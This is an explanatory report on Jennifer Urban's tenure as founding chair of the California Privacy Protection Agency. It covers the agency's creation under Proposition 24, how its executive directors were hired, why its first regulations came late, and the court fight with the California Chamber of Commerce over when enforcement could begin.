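# Jennifer Urban as founding chair of the California Privacy Protection Agency

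## What is the California Privacy Protection Agency, and how did Jennifer Urban come to chair it?

The California Privacy Protection Agency writes and enforces the rules on what businesses may do with Californians' personal information. California voters created it in November 2020, and it now uses the public name CalPrivacy. It was the first regulator in the United States devoted to privacy, as Bracy reported in *California names appointees to new privacy enforcement agency*. A board of five part-time members governs the agency. Jennifer M. Urban, a clinical professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley, has chaired the board since Governor Gavin Newsom appointed her in March 2021.

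### The 2018 law and Proposition 24

The agency's main job is to enforce the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which took effect in 2020. According to the state Legislative Analyst's summary in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2020), the act let people ask a business for a free report on the personal data it had collected or sold, tell the business to delete the data, and tell it to stop selling it. A business could not charge more or give worse service to someone who used these rights, though it could offer payments or discounts to people who let it collect and sell their data. The act covered businesses that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, handled the data of 50,000 or more consumers, households or devices a year, or earned at least half their revenue from selling personal data.

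Only the California Department of Justice, led by the Attorney General, could seek penalties. The maximum was $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for intentional ones, and a business that fixed the problem within 30 days of a warning owed no penalty.

Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), amended the CCPA. It gave people the right to correct their data, stop businesses from sharing it as well as selling it, and limit the use of "sensitive" data such as health records and Social Security numbers. It removed the 30 days businesses had to fix violations and avoid penalties, and set a penalty of up to $7,500 for violations of minors' rights. It also raised the 50,000 threshold to 100,000 and stopped counting devices, so fewer businesses had to comply. Most of the measure took effect in January 2023, but the sections creating the agency took effect immediately. It passed with 9,384,625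 votes, or 56.23%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*.

### Why a separate agency?

The Attorney General's own staff had supplied a strong argument for a separate privacy agency. In April 2019 Stacey Schesser, the supervising deputy attorney general for consumer protection, told a state Senate hearing that even after a planned expansion to 23 people, the privacy team could prosecute only three cases a year. The San Francisco Public Press, which reported the testimony, also quoted her as calling the office "way understaffed" and said she compared it with Ireland, where 140 officers enforced the European Union's data protection law in a country with an eighth of California's population. Travis LeBlanc, a former enforcement chief at the Federal Communications Commission, told the paper that staffing was not the only problem,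 because the Attorney General runs a law enforcement office that is not equipped to make policy.

Attorney General Xavier Becerra instead preferred a bill that would let individuals sue companies that broke the privacy law. Business groups opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce's advocate argued that the 2018 compromise had depended on enforcement by a regulator. The bill stalled in committee that May.

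The other argument was about money. In *A Closer Look at the CPRA's Privacy Protection Agency*, Kemp (2020) presented the history of California's earlier, small privacy office as a warning. The office had nine staff and $1.1 million in 2001, but only seven staff and $500,000 by 2011, and it closed in 2012 because of Governor Jerry Brown's budget cuts. (Tom Kemp, a technology entrepreneur who backed Proposition 24, is now the agency's executive director.) Proposition 24 therefore guaranteed the new agency at least $10 million a year, rising with the cost of living, and allowed the Legislature to add more. Alastair Mactaggart, the real estate developer who wrote the measure and largely paid for the campaign, said the guarantee would spare the agency "appropriation fight sessions", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Will Be First State With Its Own Privacy Regulator*.

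Privacy and consumer advocates were divided over the measure, and its opponents included the American Civil Liberties Union of California and the Consumer Federation of California. In the voter guide, they objected that it limited people's ability to enforce their own rights in court and asked them to trust an untested agency, "created during a budget crunch", that might let a cooperative company off with "a slap on the wrist". Elsewhere, one opponent called the agency's budget paltry, while a coalition complained that the agency would cost taxpayers more than $100 million over a decade and duplicate the Attorney General's work. Kemp fairly pointed out that the two complaints about money conflicted. His answer on duplication was weaker, because he wrote that the measure would "transfer" enforcement to the agency when the Attorney General kept a large share of it. The worry that the budget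 was too small also had some merit. Jen King, then director of consumer privacy at a Stanford Law School center, feared that $10 million was "not enough to get off the ground", and Ireland's regulator had about twice that.

### How the law divides the power

Under the statute, the Governor appoints the chair and one other of the five members, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 24. Establishment of California Privacy Protection Agency* reproduces the statute's wording that appointments "should" go to Californians with expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights. But a further section requires members to have the skills needed for the job, particularly in privacy and technology.

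Members have no fixed terms. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Handbook* (2024) explains that each serves at the pleasure of the appointing authority, for at most eight consecutive years. The act also requires members to stay free of outside influence and take instructions from no one. These provisions are slightly at odds, since the appointing authority may remove a member but not instruct one. For a year after leaving, members may not work for a business that faced an enforcement action under the act during their tenure or in the five years before their appointment. For two years after leaving, they may not represent anyone for pay in a matter before the agency.

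The agency can adopt regulations, issue subpoenas, audit businesses and fine them. In an enforcement case, it gives the business 30 days' notice and decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the business broke the law. If there is, the agency holds a hearing. If the hearing establishes a violation, the agency can order the business to stop and to pay a fine, which under the measure voters approved was up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for intentional violations and those involving minors. The business can then ask a state court to review the decision. The law also required the agency to write new regulations, including rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments (in which a business weighs, in writing, the privacy risks of what it does with data) and automated decision-making.

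The Attorney General no longer writes privacy regulations but can still sue businesses under both the 2018 act and Proposition 24. If the Attorney General opens an investigation or files a case, that office can direct the agency to halt its own work on the same matter.

### The appointments of March 2021

The four appointing authorities jointly announced the first board on March 17, 2021. *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (California Attorney General's Office, 2021) names Urban as Newsom's choice for chair. The post needs no Senate confirmation and pays $100 for each day of official work, adjusted every two years for the cost of living. The job is part-time, and Urban has remained a professor at Berkeley throughout.

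Most of Urban's career has been in law school clinics, where students work on real legal problems under a professor's supervision. After a year or so in the intellectual property group at Venture Law Group, a Silicon Valley firm, she became the first fellow of Berkeley's Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic. From 2004 to 2009 she was the founding director of a similar clinic on intellectual property and technology at the University of Southern California, with a year in the middle as interim director of Stanford's Cyberlaw Clinic. She returned to Berkeley in 2009 as a clinical professor and the Samuelson Clinic's director of policy initiatives. Her subjects have included copyright and free expression, biometrics, government surveillance and cybersecurity, according to *New Calif. Privacy Board Poised To Balance Various Interests* (Grande, 2021). Privacy was one part of this broad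 technology law background, which did not include running a state agency. That mattered in 2021 because the new agency still had to be built.

Other members filled some of the gaps:

- **John Christopher Thompson**, Newsom's second appointee, handled government relations for the organizers of the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. He had been an executive at the utility Southern California Edison and, before that, a chief of staff in the US Senate.
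- **Angela Sierra**, Becerra's appointee, had spent 33 years at the state Department of Justice. She had led a division of more than 400 people that included its privacy unit, and had overseen that unit's part in the 2019 settlement with the credit bureau Equifax over a breach affecting 147 million people. She also knew how the state makes rules.
- **Lydia de la Torre**, the Senate's choice, taught privacy law at Santa Clara University and specialized in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. She left the law firm Squire Patton Boggs to join the board.
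- **Vinhcent Le**, the Speaker's appointee, was an attorney at the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit, where he worked on consumer privacy, internet access and bias in algorithms.

Lawyers who advise companies liked the mix of board members. Cynthia Cole of the firm Baker Botts told Grande that nothing about the five "screams hyper-consumer protection or hyper-pro-business". Such lawyers could be expected to be somewhat polite because their clients would soon have to deal with the board, but the members' biographies support Cole's description.

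In her first public statement as chair, on March 18, Urban addressed both consumers and businesses. She wrote in an email that Californians deserve "control over their personal information" and protection from invasive practices (Bloomberg Law, *California Privacy Agency Board Poised to Tackle Tech Equity*, 2021). She also said that companies "need clear rules and a level playing field" (MLex, *Chair of new California Privacy Protection Agency Board lauds state's leadership*, 2021). Proposition 24 likewise directs the agency to strengthen consumer privacy while paying attention to the effect on business and innovation.

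### What the chair can and cannot do

The chair has one of the board's five votes, and the rest of the role is mostly procedural. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's handbook, which the board adopted in December 2024, Urban presides at meetings and draws up the agenda with the executive director, the full-time head of the staff. She forms subcommittees with the board's consent, coordinates the executive director's annual review, and speaks for the board to legislators and the press. She may not present a position as the board's unless the board has adopted it.

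Control of the agenda is probably the most useful of these powers. When requests for agenda items conflict, the chair decides. But if two members ask for the same item, the chair must schedule it as soon as possible unless a majority of the board objects.

The chair can act alone in the agency's name only between meetings and only with the board's authorization. The board first gave Urban this authority in June 2021 so that she could set up the agency and hire staff. Under the handbook, the chair also fills in for the executive director when the post is vacant or its holder is incapacitated. Neither power covers adopting regulations or resolving enforcement cases, because the statute does not let the board delegate those tasks. Urban also has no special role in investigations. Because the board makes the final decision in the agency's cases, its members limit themselves to setting general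 enforcement priorities.

The Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act, California's open-meeting law for state bodies, applies to all five board members. A majority, which is three members, may not discuss board business outside a public meeting. The agency must publish the agenda at least ten days ahead, with narrow exceptions, and the board may not discuss or act on anything not on it. Members may not even circulate among themselves a letter that a member of the public has sent to all of them.

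The law allows some private work. Two members can talk to each other, and a two-member subcommittee can meet in private as long as it only gives advice. The board can also meet in closed session for personnel matters and litigation. These exceptions matter when working out who did what, because some of the early drafting and hiring happened in these settings.

The record of everything else is unusually full. The act does not require word-for-word transcripts, but the agency publishes them, so most of what Urban has said as chair is available verbatim. In one transcript, she opens a September meeting in Oakland with a reminder that the act governs it (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2023). In another, she presides over the second day of a meeting in May 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026).

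### The board today

Urban is the only original member left. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November 5 and 6, 2026 lists her as chair, with Jill Hamer, Drew Liebert, Alastair Mactaggart and Nicole Ozer. Hamer, a former chief executive of a consulting firm, joined in August 2025 as Newsom's other appointee, according to CalPrivacy. Liebert, who spent two decades as a senior legislative staffer, has held the Senate's seat since April 2024. Ozer, who founded the technology program at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, is the Speaker's appointee, announced on January 12, 2026 (UC Law SF, 2026). That leaves the Attorney General's seat to Mactaggart, who wrote Proposition 24, the measure that created the agency.

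Urban still serves under her March 2021 appointment. It has no expiry date, but the eight-year limit means she must leave by March 2029. She could leave sooner. Newsom's time as governor ends in January 2027, and the next governor will then have the power to keep or replace the chair.

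## How was the agency built, and how were its executive directors chosen?

The board held its first public meeting on June 14, 2021, three months after its members were appointed. The agency still had no employees. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Minutes* (2021), four people from other state bodies staffed the meeting. One was the chief counsel of the Cannabis Control Appeals Panel, and another was an analyst at a council that coordinates homelessness funding. The other two, Philip Laird and Tiffany Garcia, came from the Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency. Both later joined the privacy agency, Laird as general counsel and Garcia as chief deputy director.

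### The hiring plan

Proposition 24 required the board to appoint an executive director. Urban proposed looking for two people, because the agency needed someone who understood rulemaking, public education and enforcement, and someone who knew how to set up a new state body. She thought one person might have both skill sets but did not want to count on it. The executive director would lead the agency and take charge of its substantive work, while a chief deputy director of administration would build the organization. Urban modeled the deputy's job on one at the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance and ethics regulator.

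The other members mostly liked the division of labor but differed on the order of hiring. Sierra wanted the executive director to have a say in choosing the deputy and the general counsel, and suggested advertising the director's job first. De la Torre wanted to advertise for a general counsel immediately and was less sure about the deputy. Le wanted the director's job posted that same day, if possible.

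Thompson worried about the months before a director arrived. Garcia confirmed that hiring one would take three or four months, and Thompson asked whether the board could find a senior person to fill in until then. Garcia was willing to look but recommended putting the effort into hiring the director.

In the meantime, much of the work fell to Urban, who told the board that its chair had to act as a kind of initial administrator. De la Torre asked whether other members could take on some of the chair's burden. Urban answered that the statute let the board delegate authority to the chair and the executive director. Laird agreed that it mentioned only those two, but wanted to research whether that ruled out anyone else. For the time being, the board settled on three advisory subcommittees. Urban still sat on two, working on regulations with de la Torre and on administration with Sierra.

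Urban then put the plan into a motion that authorized the chair to finish the job description, post it, review the first applications with staff and select a pool of candidates. The full board would conduct the interviews and make the final choice. The motion also let Urban start the approval process for the deputy and the general counsel, and ask the Attorney General's office for temporary staff. Thompson pointed out that help might come from elsewhere too, so Urban broadened the wording. The board approved the motion 5–0.

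The discussion also changed the job. Members asked for management experience and an ability to work with outside groups and other agencies, and Le also asked for attention to how privacy affects different populations. The board provisionally based the job in Sacramento. Garcia expected a salary of $11,000 to $14,000 a month, and de la Torre warned that private employers could pay much more.

A second 5–0 vote let Urban handle routine administration, such as signing contracts and hiring staff. The members were more cautious here, keeping the final say on hiring the chief deputy as well as the director. De la Torre suggested reviewing the arrangement at every meeting, and Urban agreed, so this authority would lapse at the next regular meeting unless the board renewed it. The plan was largely Urban's, but the other members limited what the chair could do alone.

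### A summer of paperwork

Urban had expected to post the director's job within days, but it took more than six weeks. She explained the delay to the board on September 7, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Board Meeting* (2021). The state's human resources department had to approve the pay, which it did on July 7. The agency then needed approval from the Department of Finance and a code from the State Controller's Office. The state's job-listing system also had no entry for the agency, "because we didn't exist yet". The advertisement appeared on July 28. Urban chose a 30-day application period to give candidates enough time, so the board did not receive applications until the end of August.

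The board had agreed in June to meet monthly, but it held no meeting in July or August. When a member of the public asked why, Urban said that the next meeting was mainly to discuss the executive director, which the board could not do before September, and that the agency had to borrow staff for every meeting. De la Torre thanked Urban for the work but remained concerned about whether the board could meet often enough to keep its deadlines.

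By September the agency's only staff member was Debra Castanon, who worked half-time as interim chief deputy director. She was on loan from the Department of General Services, where she was chief privacy officer. She had been one of the two most senior people at the state privacy office that closed in 2012. Urban and Sierra had hoped to borrow more people, but other agencies were also short of staff.

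Other departments provided most of the agency's basic services under contract. General Services handled personnel and purchasing, and Consumer Affairs supplied the website and email. Sierra drafted some of the job descriptions because the agency had no personnel analyst, and also looked into office space. Urban compared the situation to "jumping off the cliff and building the plane on the way down", an analogy she took from a fellow clinical professor.

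The deputy and general counsel posts were slower still. Each needed a justification of 25 to 30 pages, a review by the human resources department and 30 days of public comment before the agency could advertise it. Urban told the board that the aim was to start these processes early and let the new director finish them, without making decisions that belonged to the director. That was sensible, since the approvals would have taken months whoever was in charge, but it also meant the agency would have almost no senior staff when its first director arrived.

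### Choosing Ashkan Soltani

The board moved quickly once it had applications. The only substantive item on its September 24 agenda was a closed-session discussion of the executive director and the chief privacy auditor, according to Kelley Drye's *Soltani Appointed as Inaugural California Privacy Protection Agency Executive Director* (2021). On October 4 the agency announced that it had chosen Ashkan Soltani, who started the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FTC Official to Head California Privacy Protection Agency* (2021). The search took a little under four months from the June vote, in line with Garcia's estimate.

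Soltani had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, and a senior adviser at the White House. Hunton's *California Privacy Protection Agency Appoints First Executive Director* (2021) also credits him with helping to draft the CCPA and Proposition 24. He had worked on Do Not Track, a 2009 mechanism for telling websites not to track users across the internet, and on its successor, Global Privacy Control. Global Privacy Control is an opt-out preference signal, a browser or device setting that tells every website a user visits not to sell or share their personal information.

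This background suited an agency whose first big job was turning a technical statute into regulations. The board deliberated in private, so the best public evidence of its reasons is Urban's statement, which Orrick's *Soltani to head the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2021) quotes at length. Urban said that Soltani's experience in technology and privacy and his work on the two California laws gave him "a thorough understanding of California privacy law". These qualifications all concerned the substantive half of the June plan. None of the government posts that Hunton listed was in California's state administration, so the chief deputy's role was even more necessary.

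Privacy specialists generally welcomed the choice, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *FTC alum Soltani selected to lead CPPA*. Eric Goldman, a co-director of the High Tech Law Institute, expected Soltani's background to help him "get a fast start".

### From one employee to more than 40

Soltani was the agency's first employee. By the end of 2024 it had more than 40, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, and staff numbers had grown by 38% in the last year. Its budget had risen from an initial $5 million to $12.8 million for the 2024–25 fiscal year. It had small offices in Sacramento, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and much of the staff worked partly from home.

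The $10 million minimum in Proposition 24 accounts for at least $5 million of the $7.8 million budget increase, so the budget figures overstate the agency's growth. The rise in staff is better evidence of what Soltani and the administrators achieved, because money alone could not get people through the state's hiring process. Still, the agency took more than three years to approach the roughly 50 employees Sierra had mentioned at the first meeting.

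The California Privacy Protection Agency kept growing after Soltani left, though more slowly than its *Annual Report 2025* suggests. The report compares 54 positions and a budget of about $15.8 million with just over 40 employees and $12.8 million the year before. Positions can include vacancies, so they can't be compared directly with employees. The State Personnel Board's *Compliance Review Report* (2025) lists 52 authorized positions for 2024–25, so the number of positions had barely changed.

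The State Personnel Board, which enforces California's civil service rules, produced that report as part of a routine three-year review cycle. Most of its evidence came from Soltani's last year as director. Ten of the report's 15 findings were fully favorable, one was of substantial compliance, and four were of noncompliance. The reviewers examined eight of the 17 appointments made that year, along with four salary decisions, and found no problems with any of them. The agency's equal opportunity program and its policy against nepotism also passed.

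The four adverse findings were less serious than they might sound, with one partial exception:

- **Contracts:** The agency did not notify unions about one of four contracts with outside firms. It was by far the largest, a $2 million contract for media and outreach. The agency explained that General Services handled its contracting and had followed a manual that did not call for notice when a contract's value was reduced.
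- **Harassment prevention training:** One supervisor and one other employee missed the training required every two years. The agency blamed competing priorities and temporary staff shortages.
- **Leadership training:** One new manager and one of two new senior executives did not receive the required training within a year.
- **Performance reviews:** Neither of the two employees whose records the reviewers checked had received an annual appraisal. The agency had thought that appraisals were optional.

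The last finding is the hardest to excuse. The sample was tiny, but the agency's explanation suggests that the problem was general. The gap in leadership training arose partly because managers had to do the work of people they had not yet hired. The agency had hired managers first so that they could choose their own teams, as Sierra had wanted the director to do. The agency promised to correct all four problems. The review supports the agency's claim that it hired staff properly, but did not examine whether those staff wrote good regulations or enforced them well.

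The post of chief privacy auditor, which the law also requires, stayed open much longer. The board had discussed it in the same closed session as the executive director post in September 2021. The agency hired its first chief privacy auditor only in early 2026, when it also launched an Audits Division to check companies' compliance, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *CalPrivacy Director Discusses New Audits Division and Other 2026 Actions to Come* (2026). The 2024 annual report had already listed audits among the agency's divisions.

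### The handover to Tom Kemp

Soltani announced on November 8, 2024 that he would leave in January. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Executive Director To Depart in Early 2025* (2024), Urban credited his "commitment and vision" with giving the agency a solid foundation. Tiffany Garcia, who had explained the agency's finances and the state's hiring rules to the board at its first meeting, became interim executive director.

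The board named Tom Kemp as the permanent successor on March 14, 2025, and he took office on April 1. A majority of the board's five members chooses the director, according to Manatt's *California Privacy Update* (2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) quoted Urban as saying that Kemp "brings valuable experience in privacy and technology policy". This explanation was shorter and less specific than the one for Soltani.

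Kemp had co-founded and run Centrify, a cybersecurity company, and then advised on privacy bills in California and several other states. MLex's *Policy advisor Kemp appointed to lead California privacy agency* describes his book, *Containing Big Tech*, as a criticism of large technology companies' data collection and use of artificial intelligence. Soltani had worked in the federal government and helped design the technology behind opt-out signals. Like Kemp, he had not risen through California's civil service.

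Soltani helped draft Proposition 24, and Kemp had what the agency called "a key advisory role" in its passage. The board that appointed Kemp included Mactaggart, the measure's author. Businesses could reasonably worry that people who had worked for a law would read it too broadly or be slow to admit its faults. But voters had approved the law, and the executive director's job was to carry it out. Someone who knew why its provisions existed could do that sooner. The director also has no vote on the board. This only partly addresses the concern, because the director's staff draft the regulations and bring the cases, and by 2025 Mactaggart had a vote on the board.

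### Building the agency, then making privacy easier

Soltani had to build the agency and finish its first regulations. He also set up an enforcement division, which opened a complaint portal in 2023 and reached its first settlements in November 2024. These were with data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct dealings. Settlements that year brought in a little over $170,000. The agency also joined international groups of privacy regulators and signed a cooperation agreement with France's data protection authority.

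Kemp inherited a working agency and wanted to make privacy "easy" for both consumers and businesses, according to *A Fireside Chat with CalPrivacy’s Executive Director Tom Kemp* (2026) from the NAI, which represents advertising companies. In the 2025 annual report, Kemp argued that people care about privacy but lack the time and expertise to exercise their rights separately at hundreds of websites. He therefore promoted tools that work everywhere at once. The agency sponsored the California Opt Me Out Act, which requires browsers to offer an opt-out preference signal from January 2027. Newsom signed it in October 2025.

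The best-known of these tools is the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets Californians tell every registered data broker to delete their information with a single request. *California privacy enforcement in 2026* (Bracy, 2026) reports that DROP opened on January 1, 2026 and soon had more than 215,000 users and more than 500 registered brokers. The Legislature required the agency to build it when it passed the Delete Act of 2023. Kemp advised on that act before becoming director.

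Kemp continued work that had begun under Soltani. Under Soltani, the staff had spent much of 2024 consulting brokers and consumer advocates about DROP's design, and the agency had sponsored an earlier bill on opt-out signals. Enforcement became more visible under Kemp, with fines in the millions of dollars in 2025, but Soltani's staff had opened many investigations before he left, and new regulators usually need time to bring their first large cases. Kemp's main contribution was probably finishing these projects and getting them used.

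### Kemp's departure

On November 24, 2026, Kemp announced on LinkedIn that he was leaving, less than two years after taking over. His last month is December, and he starts a new job in January that he has not named, according to *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026). His announcement gave the most prominence to DROP, which by then had more than 600,000 users. He said each user had, on average, forced data brokers to make more than 200 deletions. Brokers had faced penalties for ignoring deletion requests only since August. Kemp also described the agency's work as a case study in how government can deliver innovative services.

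Smalley also lists two new privacy laws, lobbying against federal efforts to override California's rules, the agency's largest fine, and the adoption of its rules on automated decision-making. The fine, nearly $3 million against Federal Express, came in the same month as Kemp's announcement.

Smalley's report mentions no interim director and no search for a permanent one. Garcia, who led the agency between directors in 2025, was still chief deputy director in November 2026, according to the agency's agenda for that month's meeting. He would be an obvious candidate for interim director. Without an interim appointment, the job would fall to Urban as chair. The change of governor in January could also bring a new chair before the board chooses its third director.

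## What did the agency regulate first, and why did it miss its deadline?

The board's first package of regulations mostly updated the Attorney General's existing CCPA regulations to match Proposition 24. It became final on March 29, 2023, almost nine months late. The board left rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making for a later package.

### A year to write the rules

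Proposition 24 gave the agency until July 1, 2022 to adopt final regulations. Enforcement of the measure's new provisions could begin on July 1, 2023, and only for violations on or after that date. The older CCPA provisions stayed enforceable in the meantime. In *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024), the California Court of Appeal counted 15 areas that the new regulations had to cover.

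At the board's first meeting, in June 2021, Le asked how the agency could meet the 2022 deadline. California regulations need approval from the Office of Administrative Law, and Philip Laird, who was still on loan from another state agency, estimated that the board had to send that office a finished package by about mid-May 2022, according to minutes from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2021). Before that, the agency had to publish a proposal, accept public comments for at least 45 days and hold a hearing. Any later change to the text would require another round of comments.

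That left 11 months. Hiring an executive director would take three or four of them, leaving the new director about seven months to produce the rules. Thompson immediately raised concerns about the timing.

The agency also had to take over the power to write privacy regulations from the Attorney General, who kept it until six months after the agency gave notice that it was ready. Laird advised that the agency needed this power only for the final submission to the OAL and could do the earlier steps without it. In September, Urban told the board that the notice was a priority but that the agenda was too full to include it, according to an agency transcript. Soltani gave the notice on October 21, soon after starting as executive director, so the power passed to the agency on April 21, 2022, less than a month before Laird's mid-May date.

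### Three pairs and a January target

Urban and de la Torre had been advising the board on regulations since June. In September 2021 they recommended replacing their subcommittee with three new ones, and the board agreed. JD Supra (2021) lists how they were to share the work:

- Urban and Sierra took the updates to existing CCPA rules. These covered opt-outs and opt-out preference signals, the rights to delete, correct and see personal data, and what service providers may do with it.
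- Le and de la Torre took the new subjects, which were cybersecurity audits, risk assessments, automated decision-making and the agency's own power to audit businesses.
- Thompson and de la Torre took the process. They coordinated hearings and comments, and advised on whether particular topics needed rules at all.

The assignments suited Sierra's and Le's backgrounds. Urban was not on the subcommittee for automated decision-making, the subject that later caused the most argument.

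On October 5, 2021, Urban spoke about the timetable to members of the California Lawyers Association, as a private citizen and not for the board. According to JD Supra's account, the goal was to publish a formal proposal by January 2022. If the agency fell behind, it could adopt emergency regulations, which have a shorter comment period but last only 180 days unless the agency completes the regular process. Alternatively, the Legislature could extend the deadline for the rules and the date for enforcement.

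The agency published its proposal in July 2022, not January, and used the regular rulemaking process rather than emergency rules. The Legislature did not change either date. Emergency rules would not have helped much, because rules adopted on July 1, 2022, would have expired in the last days of December, just before most of Proposition 24 took effect.

### The deadline slips

Soltani told the board on February 17, 2022 that the agency would finish the rules in the third or fourth quarter, "somewhat past" the statutory date. He said the extra time would let the agency balance hiring with "substantial preliminary information gathering", according to the agency's transcript. His staff included only a deputy director of administration who had joined in December, an interim general counsel, two analysts and a law clerk, plus some help from the state Department of Justice.

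No member objected to the new timeline, and Urban, Le and Sierra supported it. Urban said gathering information was "really an important part of our task." The agency had invited written comments the previous autumn. It then held sessions with experts in late March and three days of sessions with businesses, advocates and other interested groups in May.

By May 26 the draft was mostly complete. Staff had been working on it with the subcommittees for six months, Soltani said in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2022). The Attorney General's office had written the original CCPA rules, and Privacy World's *CPPA Holds First Public Meeting Following Publication of First Draft* (2022) reported that the office and the agency wrote the new draft together. Lisa Kim, a deputy attorney general, explained the changes at the board's June 8 meeting.

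De la Torre and Thompson had planned that meeting to save time. They recommended that the board vote to start the formal process and leave detailed debate for a later meeting, because members might receive the text only days before. The board approved the draft 4–0, with one member absent, according to Kelley Drye's *CPRA Update*. The agency published its formal proposal on July 8, a week after the deadline for the final rules.

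De la Torre leaned toward having staff run the public hearing, which would not require a majority of the board to attend, but Thompson wanted the public to see that members were listening. Brian Soublet, the acting general counsel, ran the August 24 hearing, and Thompson said a few words at the start. The agency issued a revised text on November 3, and the OAL approved the final version on March 29, 2023.

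### What the first package required

The package covered 12 of the 15 areas. Its best-known rules concern opt-out preference signals. If a visitor's browser sends one, a website that sells or shares personal data must treat it as a request to stop selling or sharing that visitor's data. The visitor does not have to find and click a link. The June 2022 draft also dealt with conflicting choices, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Creating Robust Privacy Protection Rules* (2022). For example, a shopper might send the signal after joining a loyalty program that depends on sharing data.

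Other rules put the new rights in Proposition 24 into practice. A customer can ask a retailer to correct a wrong address. Someone who lets an app use their precise location for directions can tell the app's maker not to use it for unrelated purposes, because precise location counts as sensitive information. The package also covered service providers, which handle data on another business's behalf. For example, a firm that a shop hires to email its customers may not sell the mailing list.

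The package also set out how the agency would enforce the law. One rule lets it consider how long a requirement had been in force and whether the business had tried in good faith to comply. A company that made a mistake a few weeks after a requirement took effect, while still changing its systems, could ask the agency to take that into account. This rule later helped the agency in court.

### Why did the new subjects have to wait?

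Le said publicly at the May 2022 meeting that automated decision-making, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments needed "complex" regulations that "can't be rushed considering how important they are", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Initial Draft Rules to Focus on Enforcement* (2022). He asked the board to let his subcommittee with de la Torre keep working on them while the first package went through the formal process.

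This explanation fits the rest of the record. For the updates, the agency had existing regulations to amend and lawyers from the Attorney General's office who knew them, but it had no equivalent text for the three new subjects. The fourth subject assigned to Le and de la Torre, the agency's audit power, was ready and went into the first package. As early as February, Soltani had told the board that staff were still working out which items they could include. The board therefore seems to have divided the rules by difficulty, and there is no sign that Urban put her own subcommittee's work first.

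### What caused the delay?

The agency blamed slow hiring and the time it took to begin operations, according to National Law Review's *California Delays Publication Of CPRA Final Regulations* (2022). Both contributed, but the statute also left little time for either. Voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020, just under 20 months before the deadline. The four appointing authorities took until March 2021 to name the board, which first met in June, so over a third of that time had passed before it could make any decisions.

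The Attorney General took longer to complete the original CCPA regulations, despite running an established department with its own lawyers. The Legislature passed that law in June 2018 and soon moved the deadline for its regulations from January to July 2020. The OAL approved them only in August 2020, 26 months after the law passed. The agency started without staff and needed a little over 21 months from its board's first meeting. The comparison slightly favors the agency, because the Attorney General had to write the first rules from nothing and cover all the required subjects, but it still suggests that the 2022 deadline was unrealistic.

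The open-meeting law made the agency's rulemaking harder. Sidley's *California Privacy Agency* (2022) pointed out that the law had not applied to the Attorney General, who could work on the CCPA rules without deliberating in public.

The board's choices played a smaller part in the delay. It could have notified the Attorney General sooner that it was ready to make rules, although that would have been an odd claim with no staff. It also chose to hear from experts and the public in the spring of 2022 before proposing any rules, but these sessions may not have taken much extra time, because staff were drafting throughout those months.

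The strongest evidence that the agency could not have met the deadline is the length of the formal stage, which took almost nine months from the July proposal to approval. If the agency had met its January target and the formal stage had taken just as long, the rules would have become final around the beginning of October 2022, still about three months late. The board's choices could therefore account for at most six months of the delay, and probably less. Leaving out the three hardest subjects did not delay the first package and probably sped it up, but the rules on those subjects came even later as a result.

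### The Chamber of Commerce goes to court

The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's largest business lobby, sued on March 30, 2023, the day after the OAL approved the rules. It named the agency, its board members, including Urban, and the Attorney General. The Chamber argued that voters had put a year between the rulemaking deadline and the start of enforcement in Proposition 24 so that businesses could prepare. It asked the court to order the agency to promptly finish the rules on the three missing subjects, and to block enforcement of the whole act until a year after the agency adopted a complete set of rules.

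In reply, the agency argued mainly that the statute's wording, which gives a "timeline" for adopting the rules, did not create a binding deadline, and that nothing showed voters had wanted a year's grace period.

Judge James P. Arguelles of the Sacramento Superior Court ruled in *California Chamber of Commerce vs. California Privacy Protection Agency* (2023) on June 30, 2023, the day before enforcement was due to start. He held that July 1, 2022 was a real deadline, since otherwise the agency could take as long as it liked. He also agreed with the Chamber that the two dates showed voters wanted a gap between final rules and enforcement. But he thought holding up everything until the last rule was ready would defeat the voters' aim of protecting privacy, so he delayed enforcement of each regulation until a year after it became final. For the first package, that meant March 29, 2024. The older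 CCPA regulations stayed in force, and he declined to set a date for the missing rules.

In August, the agency asked the Court of Appeal to overturn this order, but did not ask it to suspend the order in the meantime. On February 9, 2024, three justices ruled unanimously for the agency. They accepted that it had broken a mandatory deadline. But a court can issue this kind of order only to enforce a clear legal duty, so the justices had to decide whether the agency had such a duty to wait a year before enforcing late rules.

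The California Court of Appeal found no such duty. The statute set a fixed date for enforcement and did not tie it to when the rules became final. The official voter guide did not explain the one-year gap either. The gap might have been meant to help businesses prepare, as the Chamber argued, or equally to give a new agency time to hire staff and set up its investigations. The justices also noted that businesses had other protection, including the agency's rule on taking time and good faith into account, and that the Chamber had not explained why it waited nine months after the missed deadline to sue.

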